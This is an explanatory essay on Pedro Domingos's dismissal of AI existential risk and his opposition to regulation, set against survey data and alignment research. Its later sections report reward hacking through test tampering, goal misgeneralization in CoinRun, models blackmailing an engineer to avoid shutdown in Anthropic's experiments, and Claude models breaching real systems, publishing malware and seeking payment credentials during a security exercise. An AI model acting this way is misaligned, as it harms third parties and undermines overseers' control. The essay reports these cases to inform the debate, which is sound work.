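# Pedro Domingos on AI risk in the Portuguese media

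## Who is Pedro Domingos, and what has he told the Portuguese media?

Pedro Domingos, born in Lisbon in 1965, is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Washington in Seattle. He works on machine learning, in which a computer derives a program from examples instead of people writing its rules. Readers outside the field mostly know him for his popular machine learning book, *The Master Algorithm* (2015), and for his impatience with talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He has told Portuguese audiences that this fear is absurd, that AI does harm because it is stupid, and that limits on the technology make matters worse.

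### From Técnico to Seattle

Pedro Domingos says on *Pedro Domingos*, his guest page for the American radio programme To the Best of Our Knowledge, that he earned a first degree (1988) and a master's (1992) at Instituto Superior Técnico, an engineering school in Lisbon. He earned a second master's (1994) and a doctorate (1997) at the University of California, Irvine, then taught at Técnico for two years before joining the University of Washington in 1999.

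Domingos was lucky to choose Irvine, where several professors were already building machine learning methods in the early 1990s, when most computer science departments paid the field little attention. *Banking on data* (Hamilton, 2016) reports that he credits their work with launching his career. His thesis was titled *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, and he has been trying to unify rival methods ever since.

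The best-known result is the Markov logic network, which joins logic to probability. Take the rule "friends of smokers smoke". In pure logic a single non-smoking friend makes the rule false, and a system that holds both the rule and the fact has contradicted itself. A Markov logic network gives each rule a weight, so that a state of the world which breaks the rule becomes less probable but stays possible. The probability of a state x is

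P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

where nᵢ(x) counts the cases in which rule i holds in that state, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z is whatever number makes all the probabilities add up to one. The larger the weight, the closer the rule comes to a strict law. Domingos explained the point of the marriage to Técnico when he won the John McCarthy Award in 2019: logic copes with the complexity of the world and probability with its uncertainty. He added that the work had gone into the making of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

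He had already won the SIGKDD Innovation Award, the top prize in data science, in 2014. IEEE.tv's *Pedro Domingos* also lists him among the founders of several research areas, including adversarial learning, the study of learning systems that face an opponent trying to fool them. In 2018 he left the university for about a year to run a machine-learning group at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

### The book, the five schools and the novel

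Domingos's clearest explanation of machine learning in Portuguese comes from *O que falta para a Inteligência Artificial nos superar?* ("What does AI still lack to surpass us?"), an episode of José Maria Pimentel's interview podcast *45 Graus*. He told Pimentel that programmers in the 1980s tried to write down expert knowledge as rules, but there were always more rules to write. One famous project was meant to solve the problem in ten years with 100,000 rules, but had not done so after thirty years and millions of rules. With machine learning, a system given patients' symptoms and the correct diagnoses learns how to get from one to the other, and more data improves it with hardly any human effort. Pimentel raised the common view that the algorithms are decades old and only the data and computing power are new. Domingos partly agreed, saying that the basic ideas date from the 1950s but that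 today's results also depend on improvements to the algorithms over the past few decades.

*The Master Algorithm* sorts the field into five schools, or "tribes", each of which borrows from a different science:

- Connectionists imitate the brain: a network of artificial neurons starts with random connection strengths, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts them to shrink the gap between the network's answers and the right ones.
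- Symbolists imitate the scientist, with programs that form hypotheses in logic, test them against data, and drop or refine the ones that fail.
- Evolutionaries breed programs, scoring each one on a task and crossing the best performers over many generations.
- Bayesians, who come from statistics, give every hypothesis a starting probability and raise or lower it as evidence arrives.
- Analogizers reason from similar cases, like a doctor who gives a new patient the diagnosis of an earlier one with the same symptoms.

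ChatGPT belongs to the connectionist school. Domingos complains that his colleagues in each school solve one problem well and then mistake it for the whole of intelligence. The master algorithm of the title would combine all five schools into a single method that could learn anything learnable from data. Técnico's *Your job is to make the old knowledge base obsolete* describes a Lisbon lecture in which he made the same case to students.

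Nobody has built such a thing, but Domingos told Pimentel that he has a method capable of discovering Newton's laws from data, and that rediscovering relativity is on his list of things to try. This ambition is important context for his other remarks, because he does not share the doubt that AI will ever amount to much, which leaves many people relaxed about existential risk.

The book found its largest audience through Bill Gates, who recommended it at the Code Conference, a technology industry event, as one of two books everyone should read to understand AI. The University of Washington (2016) announced the recommendation on 5 June of that year. The other book was *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, probably the most influential argument that advanced AI could end humanity. Domingos answered Bostrom's side of the argument well before ChatGPT, in a September 2018 article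 titled "Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them", which appears on Scientific American's page *Pedro Domingos*. Manuscrito publishes the Portuguese translation of Domingos's book, *A revolução do algoritmo mestre* (2024 printing).

In 2024 he turned to fiction with *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*, about an American presidential election in which one of the candidates is a chatbot, the "presibot". He later told a Portuguese journalist that he deliberately did not make the chatbot a character. The characters who matter are the people who built it and the people fighting to control it. The company's chief executive comes to believe that the public should share that control.

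### The quarrel of 2023

Most of what Domingos has said in Portugal about existential risk dates from the debate that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in the training of more powerful AI systems. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, another of those researchers, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

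Hinton has not softened his position since. Ma (2026), in *'Padrinho da IA' alerta*, reports Hinton's warning that an advanced system may develop sub-goals, intermediate aims for reaching the goal it was given, and come to treat people as an obstacle.

On 45 Graus, Domingos began by saying, as he once could, that the worry came from people who knew nothing about AI. He then corrected himself, granting that Hinton and Bengio are two great leaders of connectionism and that one should try to understand why people who know the subject had started to worry. He still put 99% of AI researchers on the other side, in the sense that their daily work has nothing to do with such fears. That figure is a guess about how researchers spend their time, and it doesn't show what they think about the risk.

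### What he said, in order

The earliest item is an interview with the news magazine *Visão*, most likely from 2016, prompted by Gates's recommendation. Técnico's *Pedro Domingos is one of the authors recommended by Bill Gates* summarises the interview and dates it only to "the 27th of last month". Gates spoke at the start of June 2016, so the interview can be no earlier than 27 June, and a magazine is unlikely to have waited until the next year to ask about it. Domingos said that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world, which is almost word for word a line from his book. He also said that he had met Gates a few times but did not really know him, and that a Microsoft director had passed the book on.

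**Expresso, 24 June 2023.** This essay, for the weekly newspaper's magazine, is the only piece Domingos wrote himself. It appeared three months after the pause letter, under a headline that translates as "The biggest risk of artificial intelligence is that there isn't enough of it". Pacheco-Torgal (2023), in *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence*, quotes its central claim in English. Domingos knows of no case in which an excessively intelligent AI did damage, whereas "the damage caused by AI that lacks enough intelligence is immeasurable". He ends by promising everyone an infinity of personal assistants.

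**45 Graus, 13 September 2023.** Episode 149 is a long interview and by far the fullest source. Pimentel wanted to return to AI because of ChatGPT, and the last third of the conversation deals with its dangers. Domingos argues that a Terminator-style catastrophe is absurd because a learning system stays under the control of its objective function (the score it is trained to optimize). He says the real dangers are machines that misunderstand their task and people who use AI to do harm.

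Pimentel also asked about the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's chatbot, was sentient. Domingos said he fell off his chair laughing. He explained that such a system picks the next word by imitating human writing, and that its users then project onto it the consciousness, feelings and intentions that a human writer would have. He said the story got so much attention because the reporter was clever and readers assumed that a "Google engineer" was an expert in machine learning.

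The software-generated transcript of the episode conveys the sense of the argument but often gets the exact wording wrong, so anyone quoting it should check the audio. In places, it turns "inteligência artificial" into "indigência artificial", or artificial destitution.

Lusa, Portugal's national news agency, interviewed Domingos when he gave the keynote on the first day of the 33rd congress of APDC, the Portuguese communications industry association, in Lisbon. The dispatches are undated, but the association was celebrating its fortieth year, so the interview was probably in 2024. Lusa split it into at least three pieces, which the news site Notícias ao Minuto ran in English and Portuguese.

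*The most important thing is to "be critical consumers of information"*, from Notícias ao Minuto, covers disinformation. In it, Domingos claimed that the danger of AI lies with whoever controls the system, not with the system itself, just as the danger of a machine gun lies with whoever is holding it. In *Pedro Domingos*, also from Notícias ao Minuto, he called regulation "completely wrong, particularly in Europe", and criticized the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and the GDPR, its regulation on the use of personal data. He also said that fear of AI is fear of the dark, and that the cure is to teach people how the technology works, starting at school and continuing through their working lives. A third dispatch was titled *Future? It is up to us to invent it and make it happen*, but its text has not been found.

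The most recent item, *Diella e Grok, os "chatbots" que chegaram ao topo da política* (Torrao, 2026), appeared in *Weekend* on 23 January 2026. *Weekend* is probably the supplement of that name in the business daily *Jornal de Negócios*. The item is a two-page feature by the journalist Susana Torrão that quotes Domingos alongside Vania Baldi, a sociologist at the Lisbon university ISCTE. Two news stories prompted it. Albania had made a chatbot called Diella its minister for public procurement, and the Pentagon had announced that it would run Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, on its networks.

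Domingos said that the Pentagon needs AI like any other organisation, and that ignoring it would be suicidal because it may decide future wars. But he called an AI minister highly premature, and said that even in the long run having one was unlikely and in some respects a bad idea. His main point was again about control. He said that an AI system is the property of a person or an organisation, that its owner is responsible for what it does, and that citizens should learn enough about AI to demand a say. Although he is enthusiastic about AI, he also said that nobody today should ever believe anything an AI tells them without checking it.

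The feature does not mention extinction, and the Lusa dispatches touch on it only in the remark about fear of the dark. Domingos's detailed case on existential risk, at least in Portuguese, therefore dates from the summer of 2023, when he had ChatGPT and its contemporaries in mind.

### Gaps in the record

The five items above may not be a complete list. Searches naming RTP, *Observador*, *Público* and *Diário de Notícias* found no readable interview with Domingos, and no search found anything from 2025. SIC, Renascença and *Sábado* still need separate searches. Two of the five items are second-hand, since the *Visão* interview comes from Técnico's summary and the *Expresso* essay from Pacheco-Torgal's quotations.

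Portuguese readers could easily confuse Domingos with the economist Pedro Santa Clara, who appeared on *Grande Entrevista* on the public broadcaster RTP in September 2026. Santa Clara complained of an enormous "hysteria" about AI risk and said that companies have an interest in slowing the technology down (*Pedro Santa Clara sobre riscos da IA*, 2026).

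## Why does he think AI will not turn against people?

In the last third of the *45 Graus* episode, Domingos argued that people who fear AI mix up intelligence and control, which are "completely different things". They worry, he told José Maria Pimentel, that a machine will build a more intelligent machine, and so on until nobody can control the result. In his view, control comes from the objective function, which people choose, so a system could have infinite intelligence and still be completely under control. He thinks the machine will not try to rule the world because that is not in the function.

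He had a further argument for people who know all this and still feel uneasy about machines that learn. Training, he said, is accelerated evolution towards serving us, because the programs that don't serve us are eliminated in every generation. He compared this to the domestication of wolves into dogs. Wolves kill people, but nobody goes to bed afraid that their dog will kill them in the night, and he saw no reason to fear a robot that people have shaped far more thoroughly than any dog.

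The distinction between intelligence and control is sound, and Domingos's opponents make it too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This alarms Bostrom because intelligence would not give a system good goals, but it reassures Domingos, who takes for granted that we get to set them.

### From "impossible" to 0.001%

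Domingos started by saying that it is physically and mathematically impossible for properly designed machines to spontaneously turn bad. Pimentel repeated the claim back to him, and he agreed.

Pimentel then said he was sure his own two dogs would never hurt him, but that dogs do sometimes attack their owners, perhaps because of a brain tumour. Domingos, he said, seemed to be ruling out anything similar for machines. Domingos immediately conceded that it was not impossible, but said that a tumour is a malfunction, and the odd malfunction is no reason to give up dogs. He later added that a software bug, or radiation that changes a few bits, could make a machine turn against people. He compared the danger to a mug suddenly leaping off the table, which the laws of thermodynamics allow but nobody should waste time worrying about.

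Pimentel replied that if someone built a master algorithm, the impact would be so large that any risk above zero would matter. Domingos then put the probability at 0.001%, and noted that some people say 0.1% and others 10%.

Nobody who thought the two risks were alike would put the risk from AI as high as 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The chance that random heat motion lifts a 300-gram mug by one centimetre is roughly e^(−7×10¹⁸), which is a decimal point followed by about three quintillion zeros.

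It also gives a surprisingly large answer when multiplied out. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from an extinction event of probability p is 8 billion × p:

- 0.001% gives 80,000 expected deaths.
- 0.1% gives 8 million.
- 10% gives 800 million.

Everyone multiplies by the same 8 billion people, so the disagreement is mostly about the probability, p, for which the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Domingos didn't explain how he derived his figure, what time period it covers, or exactly which events it includes. The figure can't be derived from bugs and stray radiation, because nobody knows how often a flipped bit would make a system hostile instead of just breaking it.

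The other numbers in circulation are also personal judgements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some of them from secondary sources: 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. Domingos is at the very bottom of the range, along with LeCun.

Domingos said that the dangers of AI, even if real, are insignificant next to the benefits, and that AI is much more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it. In a last objection, Pimentel replied that mistaking a bush for a lion wastes some adrenaline, but mistaking a lion for a bush gets you killed. Pimentel's point was that extinction differs from other losses because nobody recovers from it, so longer lives and other gains do not simply cancel it out.

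Domingos liked the example of the lion, but replied that an ancestor too frightened to leave the cave would have starved. He added that evolution set our level of fear in a world where the best that could happen to anyone was to eat and have children, whereas technology can now make the world a thousand times better. When Pimentel insisted that it was not absurd to fear the end of humanity, however improbable, Domingos agreed twice, though a few minutes earlier he had called the idea of a catastrophe absurd.

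His point about AI saving humanity is his best in this exchange, because it compares the extinction risk AI adds with the extinction risk it removes. Suppose other threats, such as pandemics and asteroids, would end humanity with probability b, and AI would remove a fraction f of that danger. AI then lowers the total risk, roughly, if f × b is greater than p. This is easy to believe if p is 0.001%. If p is 10%, AI would have to remove more than ten percentage points of other risk, which is possible only if b is above 10%. Domingos estimates neither f nor b, and his conclusion again depends on the value of p.

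### The sub-goal objection

Domingos raised the objection that worries the specialists, which is that people set the system's goal but the system then chooses its own sub-goals. Before he could answer, Pimentel added "or misinterprets it", and Domingos responded to that instead of the point about sub-goals. He said that systems misinterpret goals every day, but that this is stupidity, and the cure for stupidity is more intelligence. He considers it very unlikely that a machine would spontaneously decide to become lord of the world, and thinks people only imagine this because they draw a bad analogy between machines and themselves.

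This does not answer the original objection, because a system can adopt a harmful sub-goal without misreading anything. A system with a job to finish could correctly work out that it will fail if someone switches it off, or that money would help. It could do so even if nobody had put survival or money into its objective function, and without any spontaneous lust for power. More intelligence would make it better at spotting such opportunities. Hinton is describing this problem when he warns about systems that come to treat people as an obstacle, and the interview contains no reply to him.

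### What the objective function controls

Written out, training a neural network means looking for

θ* = argmin_θ (1/n) · Σᵢ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where f_θ is the network with connection strengths θ, xᵢ is one of n training examples, yᵢ is the right answer for it, and L is the penalty for getting it wrong. For a system that acts in the world, developers use a reward in place of the penalty and look for the maximum.

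Developers use the objective function, L, to train the system. Once training stops, they can stop computing L, and the system runs on the trained parameters, θ*, alone. (Domingos's description fits a route planner much better if the planner scores every possible route before picking one, because the function then governs each decision.) The claim that a trained network stays under the control of its objective function therefore means that θ* will keep behaving as the people who chose L intended, and there are two gaps in that claim.

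One is that L may not capture what people want. Developers have to use something they can measure, and a system can score well on it in ways they would hate. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The other gap would exist even with a perfect L. Many different settings of θ can have almost the same average error on the n training examples but behave quite differently on the next one. Nothing in the formula selects the setting with the intended aim.

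Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The trained AI generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the right-hand end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going for the coin.

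*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained a player on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The player did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it. It got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline player got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may just be because the trained player was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player to open chests, each of which used up a key. Only opening chests earned a reward, but there were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was always useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The player still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were worthless, which shows that it had come to pursue a sub-goal for its own sake.

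These are toy experiments, and Domingos could fairly say that they show ordinary errors that are easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the players did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and found that the player could then handle coins placed anywhere. But the fix was a better set of training examples, chosen by people who already knew what had gone wrong. The player was already good at the game, and making it more skilful without changing its aim would only have made it pass the coin sooner.

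The paper also uses evolution to argue the opposite of what Domingos argues. Evolution selects for passing on genes, yet people generally care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Accelerated evolution would have to produce a closer match between what it selects for and what the result wants. Dogs are a more encouraging example, but they have lived among people for thousands of years, and owners can usually tell whether a dog is behaving well, which is much harder with a system that knows more than its owner.

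### What models did in 2025 and 2026

Since the interview, developers have built AI agents that work for hours on their own, and the evidence about how these agents misbehave partly supports Domingos's view.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. The researchers put models from several companies into fictional workplaces, gave them goals, and closed off every acceptable way to reach them. The models consistently chose harm over failure, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They preferred an ethical route when one existed, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Domingos would presumably call the setup contrived, and it was. But the blackmail is an experimental example of the sub-goal objection, because those models acted to prevent a shutdown that would have kept them from reaching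 their goal, not because they had misread an instruction.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, then investigated why it happened and how to stop it. They think the main cause was a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chats, so when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. That text most likely included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. A system that learns by imitating human writing can pick up its behaviour from fiction, so dismissing the danger as Hollywood fiction, as Domingos did, does not rule it out.

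The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but about 10,000 such examples lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement with much less text by training the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

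This partly supports Domingos's view. People caused the problem by training the model badly and largely fixed it by training the model better. Teaching the model why some actions are better than others helped, which is at least close to his idea that machines need to understand more. But the experiments also cast doubt on control through the objective function. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

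The most serious evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each time, the model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a secret string on a target machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

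In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Nobody had told it to look for money, but it did so because money was useful for the task.

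The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but this doesn't seem to have been the kind of stupid mistake Domingos has in mind, because the model was able to read the evidence. When the investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to see that the system was real. The investigators also re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. The model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and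 attacked it.

The strongest support for Domingos here is that the investigators found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as bad. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. His claim that AI will not want to rule the world has therefore held up well so far, but the case counts against his claim that AI will do what we meant because we chose the score. Anthropic also had no warning from its pre-release tests of misbehaviour this severe.

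### Is it only outsiders who worry?

Surveys can test Domingos's view that the worry comes mainly from outside the field. The month after the episode came out, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one wording, which covered extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%; the median is 5,000 times Domingos's figure.

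Other surveys support his view better. Tech Brew (2025) reports that University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and that 54% saw more benefits than risks while only 9% saw the reverse. This is consistent with the earlier survey, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a 5% chance of ending in disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose most common top concerns for the next five years were weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralization of power. Those concerns are closer to Domingos's worries about bad people using AI than to the fear that AI itself will turn against people.

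Working in AI also doesn't guarantee that someone has thought about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. This weakens any argument, from either side, that relies on what most researchers believe.

By 2026 the worry had spread within the field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *Labs are begging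 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. People choose whether to sign a statement, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree, but the signatories build these systems and understand what an objective function is.

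## Why does he want smarter machines instead of regulation or a pause?

Domingos wants AI development to speed up because he thinks AI does harm when it is too stupid for the jobs people give it. He said so to *Visão*, with his line about stupid computers that have already taken over the world, and again in *Expresso*. On *45 Graus*, he told José Maria Pimentel that people worry about job losses, disinformation, biased software and the Terminator, which are very different dangers, yet the proposed cure is always to limit AI. He considers this backwards, because a system that makes mistakes out of stupidity will go on making them if the law keeps it stupid.

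The *Expresso* essay, in Pacheco-Torgal's translation, says that stupid AI has done immeasurable damage and that excessively intelligent AI has done none that Domingos knows of. The second claim was weak evidence in 2023, because nobody had built an excessively intelligent AI. The first is better supported, and his best example is a bank loan.

### The bank loan

American banks use learning algorithms to predict whether an applicant will repay, and critics say these systems are racially biased. Domingos thinks the problem is that the systems are too crude. The simplest is a linear regression, which adds up a few weighted facts about the applicant but doesn't model what race, sex or a house is. Pimentel suggested that a bank that uses skin colour will tend to give black people worse scores because they earn less on average. Domingos replied that colour becomes irrelevant if the system is given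 their income.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A bank has 1,000 white applicants, of whom 800 have a high income, and 1,000 black applicants, of whom 400 do. Of the high earners 95% would repay, and of the low earners 75%, whatever their colour. In symbols,

P(repay | income, colour) = P(repay | income)

The bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. A model given only applicants' colour must use the group averages, which are 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% for white applicants and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83% for black ones. The bank therefore lends to every white applicant and to no black applicant.

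| What the model uses | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Loans not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1,000 | 0 | 90 |
| Income, with or without colour | 800 | 400 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domingos is right here, because with the better-informed model the bank lends to 400 reliable black applicants whom it rejected with the crude one, and it loses less money. He makes the same argument about American rules that stop lenders from using postcodes. The rules are meant to end redlining, the practice of refusing loans in black neighbourhoods, but he says they produce a more racist result because postcodes help make race irrelevant.

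That conclusion needs an extra assumption. Banning income leads to the racist result in the first row only if the model can still see colour, or something that stands in for it, such as a surname. Pimentel noticed this and said that the lawmakers wanted banks to use neither. In that case the invented bank lends to nobody, which is bad for 1,200 reliable people but treats both groups alike. (If it settled for a 85% chance of repayment, it would lend to everybody.)

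Even the income model approves 80% of white applicants and 40% of black ones. American lawyers call such a gap disparate impact, and Domingos said it does not imply discrimination, because something other than racism can cause it. This is true of the invented bank, where colour adds no information once income is known, but someone has to check whether it is true of a real bank.

### What the repayments leave out

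Pimentel's main objection was that algorithms, like stereotypes, are useful but can keep holding back people who have already been held back. Domingos answered that it depends on what the system learns from. He said a system that learns from loan officers' past decisions will copy their prejudices, and he called using those decisions a bad idea, though sometimes the easiest option. He said it should learn from whether people repaid their loans, because "reality is reality".

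Pimentel countered that reality can reflect social bias too. Domingos agreed, and called that a different problem. He wants machine learning to describe the world correctly, and he thinks changing the world is a separate job that starts with measuring it accurately. He complained that Google and Facebook have teams working on models that represent the world as if the problem didn't exist.

A bank can't easily keep the two jobs apart, because its loan decisions change the world its model describes. A family that can't get a mortgage may build up less wealth and look like a worse risk next time, so the gap could persist even if every prediction were accurate.

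Learning from repayments also has a well-known problem, which statisticians call selective labels. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Its records therefore give P(repay | x, approved), where x is everything in the applicant's file, but the bank wants P(repay | x).

Suppose that in the past loan officers lent to only 60 of the 600 low earners among the black applicants, all with a rich relative standing guarantee, and that 57 repaid. If the file doesn't mention the guarantee, the records show a repayment rate of 95% for a group whose true rate is 75%. If the officers lent to none of the 600, the records contain no repayment data on them, and the model's predictions for them have to rely on other people's behaviour. Either way, the data again reflect the officers' decisions.

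A cleverer model can't learn from loans that were never made. The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Domingos could fairly say that a really intelligent system would suggest this, but somebody would still have to agree to pay for the bad loans.

### The law he attacked and the law that passed

His other example on *45 Graus* was facial recognition, which often works worse on black faces. He blamed a shortage of training pictures and the difficulty of reading contrast on darker skin, and wanted developers to improve the systems until they recognise everyone equally well. He said the AI Act was about to ban facial recognition instead, and called this "unbelievable stupidity".

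The law adopted in 2024 does not do that. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and the closest to his description is police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces in a street against a watch list. Article 5 of the Act allows even this, with prior authorisation, when police are searching for missing people or victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or looking for suspects in serious crimes. The Act also bans indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV to build face databases. It classes most other remote identification as high-risk, so developers may sell it if they follow the rules. Domingos spoke before the negotiations had finished, but nobody was proposing to ban the use of face recognition to unlock a phone.

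Facial recognition also raises objections besides inaccuracy. A system that recognises every face equally well has no racial bias, but its accuracy would help a government follow its opponents around a city.

Credit scoring is in the high-risk category too, so the Act permits the kind of model Domingos recommends. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use suitably representative data and to look for biases in it. In the version adopted in 2024, it also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct a bias. This is fairly close to his own remedy. The Commission argues that rules are needed because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, and so can't tell whether it treated them unfairly. If a bad model refuses someone a loan, a better model at another bank does little to help them.

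Nobody knows yet whether these rules make matters better or worse, because they don't apply until December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which will now take full effect in August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Most of the rest of the Act is in force, including eight bans that have applied since February 2025. The Commission says the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026.

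Like Domingos, Raposo (2026) thinks the law is too heavy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and considers the amendment mostly cosmetic. But she is criticising a particular law. Domingos goes much further in an English-language episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, if its title is a fair summary.

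### Money under the mattress

Domingos thinks European data law, including the GDPR, has the wrong focus. He told Lusa, in an interview published by Notícias ao Minuto, that it is concerned with protecting people's data from wicked companies when it should be concerned with how people can use their data for their own benefit and for causes they believe in. He compares keeping data private to keeping money under the mattress, where it is safe but earns nothing.

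The comparison works for data such as medical records, which may do little good in one hospital's files but a great deal when researchers can combine them with thousands of others. It works less well for the risk, because savers can withdraw their money from a bank, whereas nobody can be sure of taking back data that a company has copied. People also trust banks with their savings partly because the state supervises banks and insures deposits. And the GDPR does let people invest their data, since they can consent to its use and in many cases have it moved from one company to another.

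He wants digital literacy instead of restrictions. He puts working with AI alongside reading, writing and arithmetic, and suggests that workers assume they will be doing their jobs differently in three years. He expects companies to provide some of the training, with universities and international institutions as partners in lifelong learning, and he admits that this won't work for everyone. Literacy would help someone who uses a chatbot much more than it would help the loan applicant, who never sees the model.

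### Why not pause?

In Portuguese, Domingos dismissed moratoria in half a sentence, as one more way of limiting AI when it needs to improve. *Should AI research be paused?* gives his reasons. It summarises an English-language interview he gave to the London Futurists podcast after the March 2023 letter, which he had already called an April Fools' joke that came out a few days early.

He thought its alarm was far out of proportion to what AI could do, and was shocked that real experts had signed. He ridiculed the idea that chatbots would soon destroy all jobs or flood the internet with enough misinformation to bring down civilisation. He does expect AI to affect lawyers and teachers before building workers, which he jokingly called the revenge of the working class on *45 Graus*. He also found it laughable that experts and regulators could make AI safe in six months, when the web is more than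 thirty years old and people still disagree about how to regulate it.

Later events support the last point. The EU took three years to get from a proposal to a published AI Act, and two years later it had to postpone some of the main rules, so six months would not have been enough. But regulators' slowness is also a reason to start early, or to halt for much longer, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted. The interview places Yudkowsky in a third camp, separate from those who wanted the six-month pause and those who, like Domingos and Yann LeCun, wanted none.

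Domingos also objected to a pause on practical grounds. He argued that criminals and hostile governments will keep improving their AI whatever anyone else does, so a pause would be like forbidding better police cars while the robbers drive faster and faster ones. This is a good argument against a pause that criminals and hostile governments would ignore, but it depends on them developing their own AI. They can often rent the same model as everyone else, steal it, or download one that its developer has released, and then every improvement to the model helps them too.

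He did not see the risk as urgent because he expected human-level AI to be a long way off. Asked when AI would match people at everything, he likes to say "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", which means anywhere from ten years to a thousand. He thought it was about as likely to arrive within ten years as he was to be struck by lightning. He was happy for some people to work on existential risk, but not most of the field, and suspected that their work would be useless because the AI that eventually arrived would be so different.

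### Who is holding the machine gun?

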